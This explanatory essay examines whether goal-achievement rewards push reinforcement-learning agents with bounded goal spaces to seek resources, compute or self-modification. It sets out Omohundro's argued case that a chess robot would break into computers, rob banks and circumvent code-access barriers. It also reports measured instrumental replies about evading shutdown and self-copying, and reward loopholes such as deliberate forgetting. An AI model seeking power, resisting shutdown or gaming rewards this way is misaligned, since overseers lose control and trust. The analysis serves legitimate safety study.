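# How far rewards for achieving goals can push an agent to expand its capabilities when its goal space is bounded

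## Rewards for achieving goals, and the question of how far they push

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that chooses an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over an episode, which is one run from a starting state to a stop. Later rewards usually count for less because of a discount factor $\gamma$, a constant above 0 and no larger than 1. The agent then learns to maximise $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$ With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now.

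Suppose a robot arm is mounted over a table with a few blocks on it. The state consists of the arm's joint angles and the positions of the blocks, and an action is a command to the motors. Usually an engineer writes the reward function, which might give one point whenever the red block is on a marked square. The arm receives the points but has no access to the function, and it learns only to get the red block onto that square.

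### Rewards for knowing and rewards for doing

Developmental roboticists, who model their machines on how children learn, want a robot arm to pick up many skills without anyone assigning them. To do this, they borrowed from psychology the idea of intrinsic motivation, the tendency to explore for the sake of novelty, surprise or progress. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys this work and sorts the artificial versions into two families. An agent gets knowledge-based rewards when it meets something new or something its model of the world got wrong, and competence-based rewards when it achieves goals it has set itself. For example, an arm with a knowledge-based reward is rewarded for pushing a block off the table, but less so as it gets better at predicting the fall. An arm with a competence-based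 reward is rewarded for putting the block where it meant to, even if the result is unsurprising.

The border between the families has moved over time. Learning progress, the recent change in how well an agent does, entered the field in the 1990s as a reward for better predictions. Oudeyer and Kaplan suggested rewarding progress in competence only in 2007. Some roboticists now reserve the term "competence-based" for that case: *Intrinsic motivation learning for real robot applications* defines competence-based motivation by the robot's learning progress alone. In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) try to make a psychological theory of motivation precise with the tools of reinforcement learning, and they distinguish performing well at a task from noticing that one's skills have grown. "Competence reward" here covers both a reward for achieving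 goals and a reward for getting better at achieving them. A robot arm that always achieves its goals keeps earning the first reward but not the second.

*Agent-centric learning* (2025) criticises intrinsic motivation in general because it adds to the external reward or replaces it, and either way the agent still maximises a single number. So if maximising a reward tends to have side effects, an agent that rewards itself isn't automatically exempt from them.

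### What a goal is

In psychology, Elliot and Fryer define a goal as a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. Colas and colleagues adapt this definition for machines by representing a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$. The embedding $z_g$ is a compact list of numbers that describes what the agent is to achieve, and the goal-achievement function $R_g$ scores how far the agent has achieved it.

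For the arm, $z_g$ might be the coordinates of a target position for the red block. The goal-achievement function returns 1 if the block is within some tolerance of the target and 0 otherwise. A graded version returns the negative of the distance between block and target, so any move closer raises the value. Many states can satisfy a looser goal, such as "find a red object or a wooden one". Other goals have no point of completion. For these, the agent picks weights for several quantities and tries to make the weighted sum as large as possible.

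The goal space is the set of all goals an agent can represent, sample and earn reward for. Colas and colleagues give the typical example of target positions within a gripper's reach, where an engineer fixes the space in advance and every point in it is a valid goal. This space is bounded in the sense that its goals can involve only certain features of the world. The agent can aim for any of these positions, but it cannot represent a goal about the room, the power supply or the computer that runs it. A goal space can also be bounded in how many distinct goals it holds or how hard they get.

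The reward function usually belongs to the environment. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) contrasts this with the autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end"), which has its own reward function and a mechanism for sampling goals. Colas and colleagues classify 27 such systems. In 12 of them, an engineer supplies both the goal descriptions and the scoring, and the agent chooses only which goal to pursue next. Nine learn the descriptions but not the scoring, and six learn both. The idea has since spread to agents built on language models. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes one, Eko, which is not told to invent tasks or to play but whose activity still takes a play-like form.

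### The loop

An autotelic agent learns by running the same cycle many times over. For the arm, one pass goes like this:

1. It observes the table. The red block lies near the left edge, the blue one in the middle.
2. It samples a goal from its goal space: the red block, ten centimetres to the right of the blue.
3. It acts. The policy takes both the state and the goal embedding as input, so a single policy can serve every target. The arm nudges the red block and leaves it six centimetres short, and the whole movement goes into memory.
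4. It scores the attempt with its own goal-achievement function, which returns 0. Many systems also score the same movement against another goal, the spot where the block did come to rest, and by that standard the movement succeeded. Colas and colleagues call this hindsight learning and credit it with a dramatic gain in how much an agent learns from each attempt.
5. It updates the policy, so that movements which earned reward become more likely when the same goal comes up again.
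6. It updates the goal space and the rule for sampling from it. A fuller autotelic agent revises its embeddings and its goal-achievement function too; a simple one changes only which goals it tries next.

Learning progress is usually used in that last step. Suppose the arm's success rate has risen from 95% to 96% close to its base and from 40% to 55% in the middle of the table, and has stayed at zero in a far corner it cannot reach. A sampler that follows learning progress chooses goals in the middle. One variant in the survey multiplies progress by the remaining failure rate, which gives 0.15 × 0.45 ≈ 0.07 for the middle and 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004 near the base. Most such samplers use the absolute size of the change, so they also return to skills that are getting worse.

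The competence reward can enter the loop in two places. The goal-achievement function trains the movements, and learning progress guides the choice of what to practise. Neither refers to tools, electricity or processors. The reason to think those things might matter to such an agent comes from a separate argument about goals in general.

### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share a set of them. He called them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, and his example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) develops the example. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money for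 chess books and tutors would help it play better, so it has reason to acquire both, by breaking into computers or robbing banks if necessary. It also has reason to make its search algorithm more efficient, because it only has to make the improvement once to benefit for as long as it plays. Eventually it has reason to redesign itself altogether. Designers might try to prevent this by denying the system access to its own code, but Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, predicted that a capable system would treat the barrier as a problem to solve.

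Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, some objectives raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, for example, but no drive to do so. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the standard view that AI will seek to improve itself. He treats words like "want" as metaphors when applied to AI. For him it is enough that an agent able to carry out complex plans will act as if it had reasons and fears.

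Bostrom's list includes self-preservation and the protection of one's present goals. The items that bear on whether an agent expands its capabilities are these:

- Resources are whatever widens the actions an agent can take, such as tools, materials, money or energy.
- Compute, the processing power available for acting, planning or learning, is a resource too, but it deserves separate treatment because an agent can turn it directly into better decisions.
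- Self-modification is a change to an agent's code, weights or tools that results from the agent's own actions. The arm's policy changes every time the loop reaches step 5, and that does not count, because the training procedure makes the change. An arm that typed a new control program into its own computer would qualify.

Writers once doubted that self-improvement was technically viable, but *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes it as increasingly feasible now that language models can evaluate their own output.

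Bostrom qualified the thesis, noting that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and that an agent may prefer less intelligence if it requires a lot of resources. His example is the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it finds a rock, attaches itself, and digests part of its brain. He expected an agent to place a very high value on cognitive enhancement in one special case, where its final goals are "fairly unbounded" and it can become the first superintelligence. Some goals also discourage an agent from expanding its capabilities. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

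### Nothing left to strive for, or always something more

On one view, a competence reward over a bounded goal space gives an agent reason to acquire resources or compute, or to modify itself, only until it has mastered that space. Once a robot arm places every block within tolerance every time, its reward has saturated, meaning that further capability, such as a faster processor, would add little or nothing to it.

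A more sweeping version holds that the incentive never arises. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goals have meaning only within the search space its makers defined them in, so more computing power could never lead it to look for ways of winning outside the game. This works for a program that only ever considers chess moves, but less well for a robot arm that moves through the same physical world as its own power cable. The post itself goes on to raise the case of algorithms with a wider search space.

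Realistic goal spaces can also be too large for an agent to master in its lifetime, as Colas and colleagues point out. The people who build these agents regard a bounded goal space as a defect rather than a safeguard. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (2022) argues that the goals agents generate often stay within the range of effects they have already experienced, which keeps the agents from open-ended discovery.

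The opposite answer is that more resources help an agent achieve almost any goal, even a modest one. Bostrom considers an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then acquire more resources for further checks. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and no better action is available, it never has a reason to stop. Similarly, the arm could add a second camera to confirm that the block lies within tolerance, and then a third.

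Much depends on how easily an agent can acquire resources, and Bostrom himself says that agents without easy ways to do so may often find it not worth the effort. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the thesis on agents with randomly chosen desires. He finds biases towards certain kinds of choice, such as those that leave less to chance, which is a more limited result than a general pull towards everything on Bostrom's list. The two answers disagree most sharply about the last fraction of a percent of the chance of success. More resources cannot improve the reward of an arm that is certain to succeed, but an arm that succeeds 99.9% of the time could still gain the remaining 0.1%. Whether it should try depends on what it can reach and how much effort that takes.

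### The agent's incentive and the designer's decision

Capabilities can also grow without the agent having any incentive to expand them. An engineer may run the arm's loop for another million episodes, move it onto faster hardware, or give it a larger table. The arm becomes more capable and gains compute without acting to get either. An agent has an incentive to acquire compute only if it can take an action that would bring more compute and having more would raise its future reward.

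Designers can also face pressure to make their systems more general. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, report Eric Drexler's view that AI development could become superhuman using specialised tools, without any goal-pursuing agent. They contrast this with the worry of Bostrom and the writer Gwern that people will find it too tempting to make such tools more general, since a more general tool can take over more work. A bounded goal space does not prevent this, because the same people can enlarge it.

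Training an agent for longer may also change how readily it turns to instrumental strategies, and the direction of the change is not obvious. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 prompts to a language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its training. The prompts covered matters such as evading shutdown or copying itself, and a second model judged whether each reply showed instrumental reasoning. The reinforcement-learning part of the training rewarded answers that an automatic checker could verify, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Because the task is set from outside, this is not a competence reward, but the checker works like a goal-achievement function with a maximum score. The share of replies showing instrumental reasoning rose from 25.0% before preference tuning to 38.2% after it, peaked at 46.1% early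 in reinforcement learning, and fell to 11.8% by the end.

Most of the rise thus came before reinforcement learning began. The peak is the least reliable figure in the series, because two judge models agreed on only 55% of the replies at that point. The later fall is better supported, since 13 prompts stopped drawing instrumental replies between the first stage and the last, and three started to. If the developers had stopped at step 200, they would have released a model that gave such replies about four times as often as the one they released. Alparslan and colleagues add that such a reply does not show that the model holds a corresponding goal.

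## How a fixed or learned goal space caps the reward

The competence reward an agent can get from a goal space depends on the scope, number and difficulty of its goals. Scope is the set of features of the world that the goals can involve, and number is how many distinct goals the space contains. Difficulty is limited if some finite level of capability would be enough to master every goal. A goal space can be limited in any one of these ways without being limited in the others, and only a limit on difficulty guarantees that the reward saturates.

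The robot arm whose goals are target positions for a red block has infinitely many goals, because any point on the table is a valid target. The goal space is still narrow, because every goal concerns the position of one block. The difficulty of the goals is also limited, because the goal-achievement function allows a tolerance. Suppose the table is a square one unit wide, and a placement counts if the block ends up within 0.05 units of the target. If the table is divided into 15 rows and 15 columns of small squares, the centre of each small square is less than 0.05 units from every point in it. An arm that can put the block on each of the 225 centres can therefore achieve every goal, and greater precision would not earn it any more reward.

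Tightening the tolerance to 0.005 units makes the same goal space harder to master, because the arm needs about 20,000 placements instead of 225. If the agent can choose the tolerance as well as the target, and there is no smallest tolerance, then no finite precision is enough to master every goal, even though each goal still concerns the position of one block. The survey by Colas and colleagues includes an agent, built by Fournier and colleagues, whose goals are levels of precision in a reaching task. The levels form a fixed list, so an agent that achieves the finest one has no harder goal left.

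A goal space can also contain a single goal with no limit on difficulty. For example, "walk as fast as possible" sets no top speed, although a robot's legs may limit how fast it can walk.

The scope of a goal space determines what the goals are about, but it doesn't limit how the agent achieves them. A robot arm whose goals concern only a block can still use anything within reach to move it.

### Where existing designs close

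In most systems an engineer sets the limits by hand. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) trained a simulated arm that faces two cubes. The goals come in modules, each with its own goal space and test of success: moving the gripper to a point in the air, pushing a cube to a point on the table, lifting it to a point in the air, and stacking it on the other cube. The arm succeeds when the distance to the target falls below 0.05 units. For stacking, the gripper must also end up clear of the cube, so holding a cube in the right place doesn't count as stacking it.

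Every target in CURIOUS is a point in two or three dimensions. Targets cover only the coordinates of the gripper and the cubes, and the tolerance for reaching them limits how difficult they can be. An engineer can add modules, and quick tests suggested that the method could handle at least ten achievable ones, but the agent cannot add any itself.

XLand, the simulated 3D world in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), has a much larger goal space, also written by hand. Its goals are logical formulas built from predicates, which are statements that are true or false of the current state, such as that a player is near an object, sees it or holds it. Five predicates have 32 possible combinations of true and false. A goal could in principle accept any subset of these combinations, so there are about 4.3 billion distinct goals, but they can only be about what those five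 predicates describe.

The limit on difficulty is less clear in XLand because its worlds include multiplayer games. If two players' goals both require holding the same object, only one can succeed, so the same goal gets harder as the opponent improves.

Other agents learn their goal descriptions. RIG and Skew-Fit, two systems in the survey, set themselves images as goals. Both train a variational autoencoder on images the agent has already seen. This neural network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from the list. RIG draws a list from the network's own distribution and uses it as the target. Skew-Fit favours regions of the goal space that the agent has rarely visited, to cover the space more evenly. In both systems, an engineer still supplies the reward, which rises as the compressed current image gets closer to the compressed target and reaches its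 maximum when the two match.

An image goal covers whatever the camera records and the network preserves. This can include things no engineer chose, such as a power cable lying in the picture. Colas and colleagues still count these goal spaces as bounded, because the agent learns its representations only within the visual domain. Image goals also include things the agent cannot control. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives the colour of the sky as an example. If the target image shows a blue sky and the day is grey, the agent cannot bring its distance to the goal to zero, however capable it becomes.

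Some agents also learn the scoring. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, a method that gives the agent only a fixed number of skill labels. At the start of each episode the agent draws a label at random and acts under it until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to infer the label from the states the agent visits. The agent's reward rises with the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct label. With no other reward, a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips, and a simulated ant learned to jump and to walk in curves.

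A DIAYN label starts with no meaning and gains one from the behaviour the agent learns for it. An engineer chooses the number of labels, and so the number of goals. The goals cover only the part of the state that the discriminator receives, which according to the survey is often just a few dimensions, such as the agent's position on a map.

### Goals near what the agent has already met

A learned goal space is limited by the agent's experience rather than by what an engineer specified. To choose a goal, the agent needs some way to tell which descriptions are valid. Some systems reuse descriptions of states the agent has been in, and others train a generative model on those states. Either way, Colas and colleagues argue, the agent can sample goals only within the convex hull of those it has already encountered. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and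 every straight line between any two points in the region. For example, an arm that has seen a red block in three places can aim to put it anywhere in the triangle between them, but nowhere outside it.

The hull is a rough guide to what the agent can sample. An agent that only replays past states samples just those states, which are much less than the whole hull. A variational autoencoder usually draws from a bell-shaped distribution with no edge, so it can occasionally produce a description slightly beyond anything in its data. The hull can also contain impossible goals. If a wall stands between two places where the block has been, the point halfway between them may lie inside the wall.

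The hull grows as the agent gains experience. Suppose the block has never been more than 30 centimetres from the arm's base. If the arm aims for 30 but misses slightly and the block slides to 31, the arm can aim for 31 from then on. Skew-Fit should speed this up, because it samples more from thinly covered regions, and the edge is often one of them. The growth still depends on accidents, since the arm cannot deliberately aim for a place beyond anything it has seen. Even so, a learned space that is closed at any one moment can grow much larger within a month.

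One way out of the hull is to state goals in language, which lets an agent recombine the parts of old goals. Another is to give the agent more than one goal space. The survey describes a proposal by Etcheverry and colleagues (2020) called meta-diversity, in which an outer loop learns different ways of describing outcomes, each of which defines a goal space, and an inner loop looks for a variety of behaviours within each space. For example, an arm might start with a space for the positions of blocks. The outer loop could then add a space for the angles between blocks, and later one for the patterns their colours make.

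With this arrangement, mastering one space no longer exhausts the agent's goals, because the outer loop can supply another. This loosens the limits on scope and number but doesn't remove them, because the agent still has to compute every new description from what its sensors record. A robot arm with a camera fixed on the table can invent many ways to describe the table but cannot describe the next room. The survey leaves open how an agent should transfer skills between such spaces and how it should choose among goals of different kinds.

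Hierarchical goal spaces differ from hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a high-level policy tries to earn its own reward by setting a series of subgoals for a low-level policy. An engineer usually defines the space of subgoals, such as positions in a maze. Setting subgoals helps an agent reach distant goals, but it does not by itself give the agent new kinds of goals.

### Reward that keeps flowing and reward that runs out

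Suppose an agent earns one point for each success. If it succeeds with probability $p$ and has $n$ attempts ahead of it, it can expect $np$ points, and a perfect agent would earn $n$. Further capability is therefore worth at most

$$n(1-p).$$

With 1,000 attempts ahead, one point per success and a success rate $p$ of 99%, the agent expects 990 points, and a 100% success rate would add 10. At 99.9%, it would add one. The total grows with every attempt, but the marginal reward, the extra reward from extra capability, shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 1. Discounting changes only the effective number of attempts. If each attempt counts for 99% as much as the one before, an endless series gives the same expected total as 100 undiscounted attempts.

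The marginal reward determines whether a better arm is worth having, while the total reward can determine whether it is worth continuing at all. CURIOUS shows how much the total depends on the scoring convention. Its arm receives 0 for each step at which the cube is on target and −1 for every other step. The highest possible total is 0, so a perfect arm gains nothing by continuing. If an engineer added one point to every step, the same arm would keep collecting reward for as long as it ran.

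If every episode has the same length, giving points for success and giving penalties for failure rank all policies in the same order, so they give the agent the same reasons to improve. They differ if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. Points for success make a longer episode worth more, while under penalties for failure, an agent that keeps missing does better if the episode ends early.

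The penalty for each step also raises the skill level at which the reward saturates. The arm loses a point for every step before it reaches the goal, so an arm that succeeds every time still gains by arriving in 12 steps instead of 20. Its reward saturates only when it reaches the goal as quickly as its motors allow.

An agent's maximum success rate on a task is sometimes well below 100%. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), an agent playing the video game Minecraft can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If it starts there 20% of the time, its success rate can't exceed 20%, even if it has learned the task perfectly.

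Other agents can also cap the reward. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* describes an environment where doors open only when two agents bring matching keys, and each agent picks its own goal from the same fixed set. If the set holds ten equally likely doors, two agents will pick the same one only a tenth of the time, however good they are at carrying keys. Communication helped, and agents that learned to signal their goals to each other before setting out did as well as agents given matching goals by a central procedure.

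A reward for learning progress runs out in a stricter sense. Let $C_t$ be the agent's success rate on a goal at time $t$. Its progress over one period is $C_{t+1}-C_t$, and when these differences are added up, everything between the first and last values cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(C_{t+1}-C_t)=C_T-C_0\le 1.$$

An agent whose success rate on a goal rises from 0 to 100% earns a total of exactly 1 on that goal, however the rate changes in between. If the agent forgets the skill and relearns it, the loss and the gain cancel out. Discounting cannot raise the total above 1, because the discounted sum equals a weighted average of the later success rates minus the starting rate.

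With ten goals, an agent rewarded for signed progress in competence can earn at most 10 over its lifetime. After that it earns nothing, even if it succeeds at every attempt. A competence reward for success also stops increasing once the agent has mastered every goal, but the agent keeps earning it with each success. The outer loop that Etcheverry and colleagues propose would raise the cap on the progress reward by up to one point for each new goal.

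The exact cap depends on how the agent measures progress. CURIOUS compares the success rate over the last 300 self-tests with the rate over the 300 before them. If the agent received that difference as a reward after every self-test, each improvement would count 300 times, and the cap would be 300 per module instead of 1.

CURIOUS uses the absolute change in competence, and the sum of these changes has no cap. Raising competence from 0 to 100% earns 1, forgetting the skill earns another 1, and relearning it earns 1 more, so each round of forgetting and relearning adds 2. The sum is also uncapped if only improvements count, but each round then adds 1.

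An agent that was rewarded for absolute progress, and could plan over its own training, would therefore have a reason to forget things on purpose. CURIOUS avoids this incentive because it uses absolute progress only to decide what to practise, and the arm's movements still earn a reward of 0 or −1. The selector also doesn't plan. It picks modules at random 40% of the time, and otherwise in proportion to their recent absolute progress.

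Choosing what to practise by absolute progress helps an agent recover skills it starts to lose. In one run, the arm's success at lifting a cube fell after about 80,000 episodes. Because the drop counted as progress, the arm went back to practising the skill. Colas and colleagues then tested the effect by shifting the arm's perception of one cube by 0.05 units partway through training. Agents that chose modules by absolute progress regained 95% of their earlier performance within 43,000 episodes, while agents that chose at random needed 78,000.

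### The logarithmic cap on discrete skills

The reward in DIAYN has an exact ceiling. At each step, an agent in state $s$ acting under label $z$ earns

$$r=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z),$$

where $q(z\mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct label and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that label in the first place. If there are $N$ equally likely labels, the second term is always $\log N$. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the reward cannot exceed $\log N$. As Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, point out, it is zero when the discriminator spreads its guess evenly over all the labels and $\log N$ when the discriminator is always certain and right. For 50 skills the ceiling is about 3.9 nats per step, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

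The agent earns most of this reward well before the discriminator is certain of the correct label. When the discriminator gives that label a probability of 90%, the agent receives 3.81 nats. At 99% it receives 3.90, and at certainty it receives the maximum, 3.91. Going from 90% to certainty adds less than 3% of the maximum. The reward has no lower bound. It turns negative when the discriminator gives the correct label less than a 1 in 50 chance, and it can become very negative when the discriminator is confident in a wrong label.

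If some labels are more likely than others, the cap holds only on average. A label drawn once in a thousand times can earn 6.9 nats in a single step, but it comes up too rarely to lift the average above $\log N$. *VendiRL* (2025) notes that the term $-\log p(z)$ is highest in expectation when an agent selects its skills uniformly at random. Eysenbach and colleagues kept the probabilities equal for a practical reason. They found that an earlier method, which learned the probabilities, soon sampled only a handful of skills, because the more distinct skills came up more often and so received all the training.

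Adding labels raises the ceiling slowly. Going from 50 skills to 100 adds 0.69 nats, and doubling the ceiling from 3.9 to 7.8 nats takes 2,500 skills. Achiam and colleagues, whom Strouse and colleagues cite, proposed adding labels during training each time the agent does well enough with the current set. The agent's success then raises the cap, although an engineer still writes the rule for adding labels.

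The number of states an agent can reach can also cap the reward below the limit set by the number of labels. If an agent can reach only 20 distinguishable states, its average reward cannot exceed $\log 20$, or about 3.0 nats, because 20 states are too few to distinguish 50 labels. Reaching more states would then raise the maximum reward until each skill can have states of its own. After that, a larger world adds nothing to this reward. For simple grid worlds, Eysenbach and colleagues show that the best solution divides the states evenly among the skills. Fifty skills would get two squares each on a grid of 100 squares and four each on a grid of 200, but the maximum reward for distinguishability would be the same.

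The cap limits the reward available at each step, and an agent below it may have to take several steps that earn nothing before reaching states where it can earn more. Eysenbach and colleagues started an agent in a narrow hallway, where its skills overlapped, and it learned to leave for a large room where the skills could move apart.

DIAYN also gives the agent a small bonus, with a weight of 0.1, for acting randomly. The $\log N$ figure does not include this bonus. If actions are limited to a fixed range, the bonus also has a maximum, which the agent reaches when it chooses every action with equal probability.

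The reward can discourage exploration even when the agent has a lot of reward left to earn. Strouse and colleagues pointed out that the discriminator has no data about states the agent has never visited, so it tends to guess badly there. The agent receives a low reward for entering a new state and learns to stay where it was, even if the new state would eventually have helped to separate its skills. They trained several discriminators and gave the agent a bonus in states where the discriminators disagreed. Disagreement is high in new states and disappears once the agent has visited them often enough, so the bonus does too. Agents with the bonus learned more skills than agents without it, both in a small grid world and across 57 Atari games.

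### A fixed list of 107 Minecraft items

In 2021 Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents on a goal space of 107 items that a player can obtain in Minecraft. Some, such as dirt, lie on the surface. Others, such as diamond tools, are far harder to obtain because they require a long series of earlier items. The player needs wood to make the tools that mine stone, stone to make the tools that mine iron, and so on. The number, scope and difficulty of the goals are therefore limited, since every goal is to obtain one of these items.

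The agent saw the game as a small video image, along with facts about its state such as the contents of its inventory. It received a code naming one item, had five minutes of game time to obtain it, and earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded. It then received a new target item in the same world. An episode ended after 30 minutes, after two failures in a row, or when the agent died. Kanitscheider and colleagues counted an item as learned if the agent obtained it in more than 5% of attempts, and they compared five ways of training.

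| Training method | Items learned, out of 107 |
|---|---|
| Every item equally likely as the goal | 17 |
| The same, with a fixed bonus for collecting any item on the list | 43 |
| The same, with the bonus only for items not yet learned | about 70 |
| Goals chosen by learning progress, improvements only | 79 |
| Goals chosen by learning progress, improvements and losses | 82 |

Both learning-progress methods kept the bonus for items not yet learned. Each method had only one run, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, although Kanitscheider and colleagues report that runs varied little. They describe the study as partial work, shared without the checks a full paper would need. The gaps between 17, 43, 70 and 82 are wide enough to take seriously, but the gap between 79 and 82 could be noise.

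A flat learning curve can be mistaken for saturation, in which an agent has no reward left to gain from further capability. For example, the agent that learned 17 items stopped progressing early, and further training did not help, but each of the 90 remaining items would still have earned it reward. It stalled because it almost never obtained a difficult item while that item was its goal, so it had almost no successes to learn from.

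The bonus for collecting items has its own cap. The first copy of an item in an episode adds 0.5 to the reward, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and so on, so the total for any one item stays below 1 however many copies the agent collects. Because an agent could have got round this by dropping an item and picking it up again, Kanitscheider and colleagues gave the bonus only when the agent held more copies than at any earlier point in the episode. Absolute learning progress has a similar loophole, in that an agent can lose something and be rewarded for getting it back.

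Another drawback of the fixed bonus was that an agent that was supposed to find a difficult item could often earn more by picking up easy ones. The designers therefore removed an item from the bonus once the agent obtained it on request more than 10% of the time, and put it back if the rate fell below 10%.

The learning-progress methods chose which item to ask for next by comparing a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of the success rate on each item. Before comparing them, the designers passed both averages through a function that stretches differences at the low end:

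$$f(p)=\frac{0.9\,p}{0.8\,p+0.1}.$$

The function rises from 0 to 1 with the success rate, but it reaches 0.5 when the success rate is only 10%. An improvement from 0.01% to 5% therefore counts as about 0.32 of progress, while one from 95% to 99.99% counts as about 0.006. Kanitscheider and colleagues chose this weighting because they wanted the agent to learn many items rather than perfect a few. They used the function only to guide the choice of goals. If a designer used it to compute the reward, the agent would get almost no reward for the last few percent of reliability.

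Unlike the other learning-progress method, the one that tracked only improvements led the agent to repeatedly forget many items and relearn them. If the agent happened to improve at collecting saplings, for example, the method set saplings as a goal more often, so the agent spent more time on the surface and improved at other surface items too. Meanwhile, it lost the skills it needed underground, but the method did not adjust the goals because it did not track losses. After 1,000 to 2,000 training updates, the method detected some progress underground, and the agent quickly relearned the lost items.

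The method that also tracked losses avoided these cycles because it used absolute learning progress to choose what to practise, and so returned to an item as soon as the agent began to forget it. If the same measure were used as a reward, the agent would earn twice as much for a round of forgetting and relearning as it would from a measure that counts only improvements. Absolute learning progress can therefore encourage an agent to forget only if the agent is trained to maximise it.

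The best agent learned every surface and stone item, most of the iron and redstone items, half of the gold items and a few diamond items. It obtained four more items in under 5% of attempts and never obtained the remaining 21. These results reflect what one training budget could achieve in 2021, not a limit on the task. A month later, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* reported results for the much larger goal space of XLand. It trained agents in generations, each of which started by learning from the best agent of the previous generation, and tested them on tasks held out from training. The only tasks they failed outright were a small percentage that are also impossible for humans.

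Teodorescu and colleagues write that such training ideally progresses from easier to harder goals and ends once the agent has mastered every skill it can achieve. The Minecraft agent had not reached that point after three weeks, with 25 items on its list still unlearned.

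## Why a bounded goal can still make resources worth acquiring

A bounded goal space doesn't limit what an agent can use to earn its reward. As long as some of its attempts fail, more resources could turn some of those failures into successes. For example, the Minecraft agent still had 25 items left to learn when its training ended. It could earn at most one point each time it obtained a requested item, but a better pickaxe might have helped it earn that point more often.

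### More options never make the best one worse

Suppose a robot arm can choose from a set of plans $A$, and plan $a$ earns an average reward of $U(a)$. The highest value the arm can attain is

$$V(A)=\max_{a\in A}U(a).$$

If a new tool adds plans to the set, making a larger set $B$, then $V(B)\ge V(A)$, because the arm can ignore the tool and use its old plan. The value rises only if one of the new plans beats the old best. For example, if the arm's best plan succeeds 90% of the time, a new tool is worth having if it allows a plan that succeeds 95% of the time, but not if it only allows plans that succeed 80% of the time. If the best plan already succeeds every time, no tool can raise the value.

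This assumes that the tool is free, that owning it does no harm, and that the arm always picks the best plan. A learning agent may not, because it has to try the new plans to find out which are good, and it may do worse in the meantime.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves more general versions of the result. He represents a situation as a tree of choices and chance events whose branches end in outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome. One situation gives the agent more power than another if it makes a wider range of lotteries available. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, he draws them at random, treating all outcomes alike and excluding no possible ranking of them. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose a situation that offers every lottery another does and some extra ones. The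 choice is not certain, because the extra lotteries may be no use for its goals.

The choice becomes practically certain if the new situation widens the range of lotteries in every direction, so that whatever the agent could do before, it can now shift a little more probability from any outcome to any other. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute may work like this, though he grants that assuming they help with every goal takes quite a bit of idealisation.

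Tarsney scales all utilities to lie between 0 and 1, so his results hold for agents whose reward has a cap. However, an agent that can already ensure success can't widen its range in every direction, because no resource can raise a probability above 100%. The guarantee that more resources are worth having therefore no longer applies to such an agent.

### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

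*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a model in which an agent can gather resources in one region of the universe and spend them in another. Each region has its own state. At every time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and the action it takes determines the region's next state and the resources the agent gets back. The agent picks the strategy with the highest utility, which depends only on the final state and is the sum of one term for each region.

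Suppose the robot arm's table is one region and a supply cupboard within its reach is another. All of the arm's goals concern blocks on the table, so its utility is the same whatever happens to the cupboard. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the agent indifferent to such a region. It acts there only to gain resources for use elsewhere. Narrowing the scope of a goal space therefore makes the agent indifferent to more of the world, and their theorems assume this kind of indifference.

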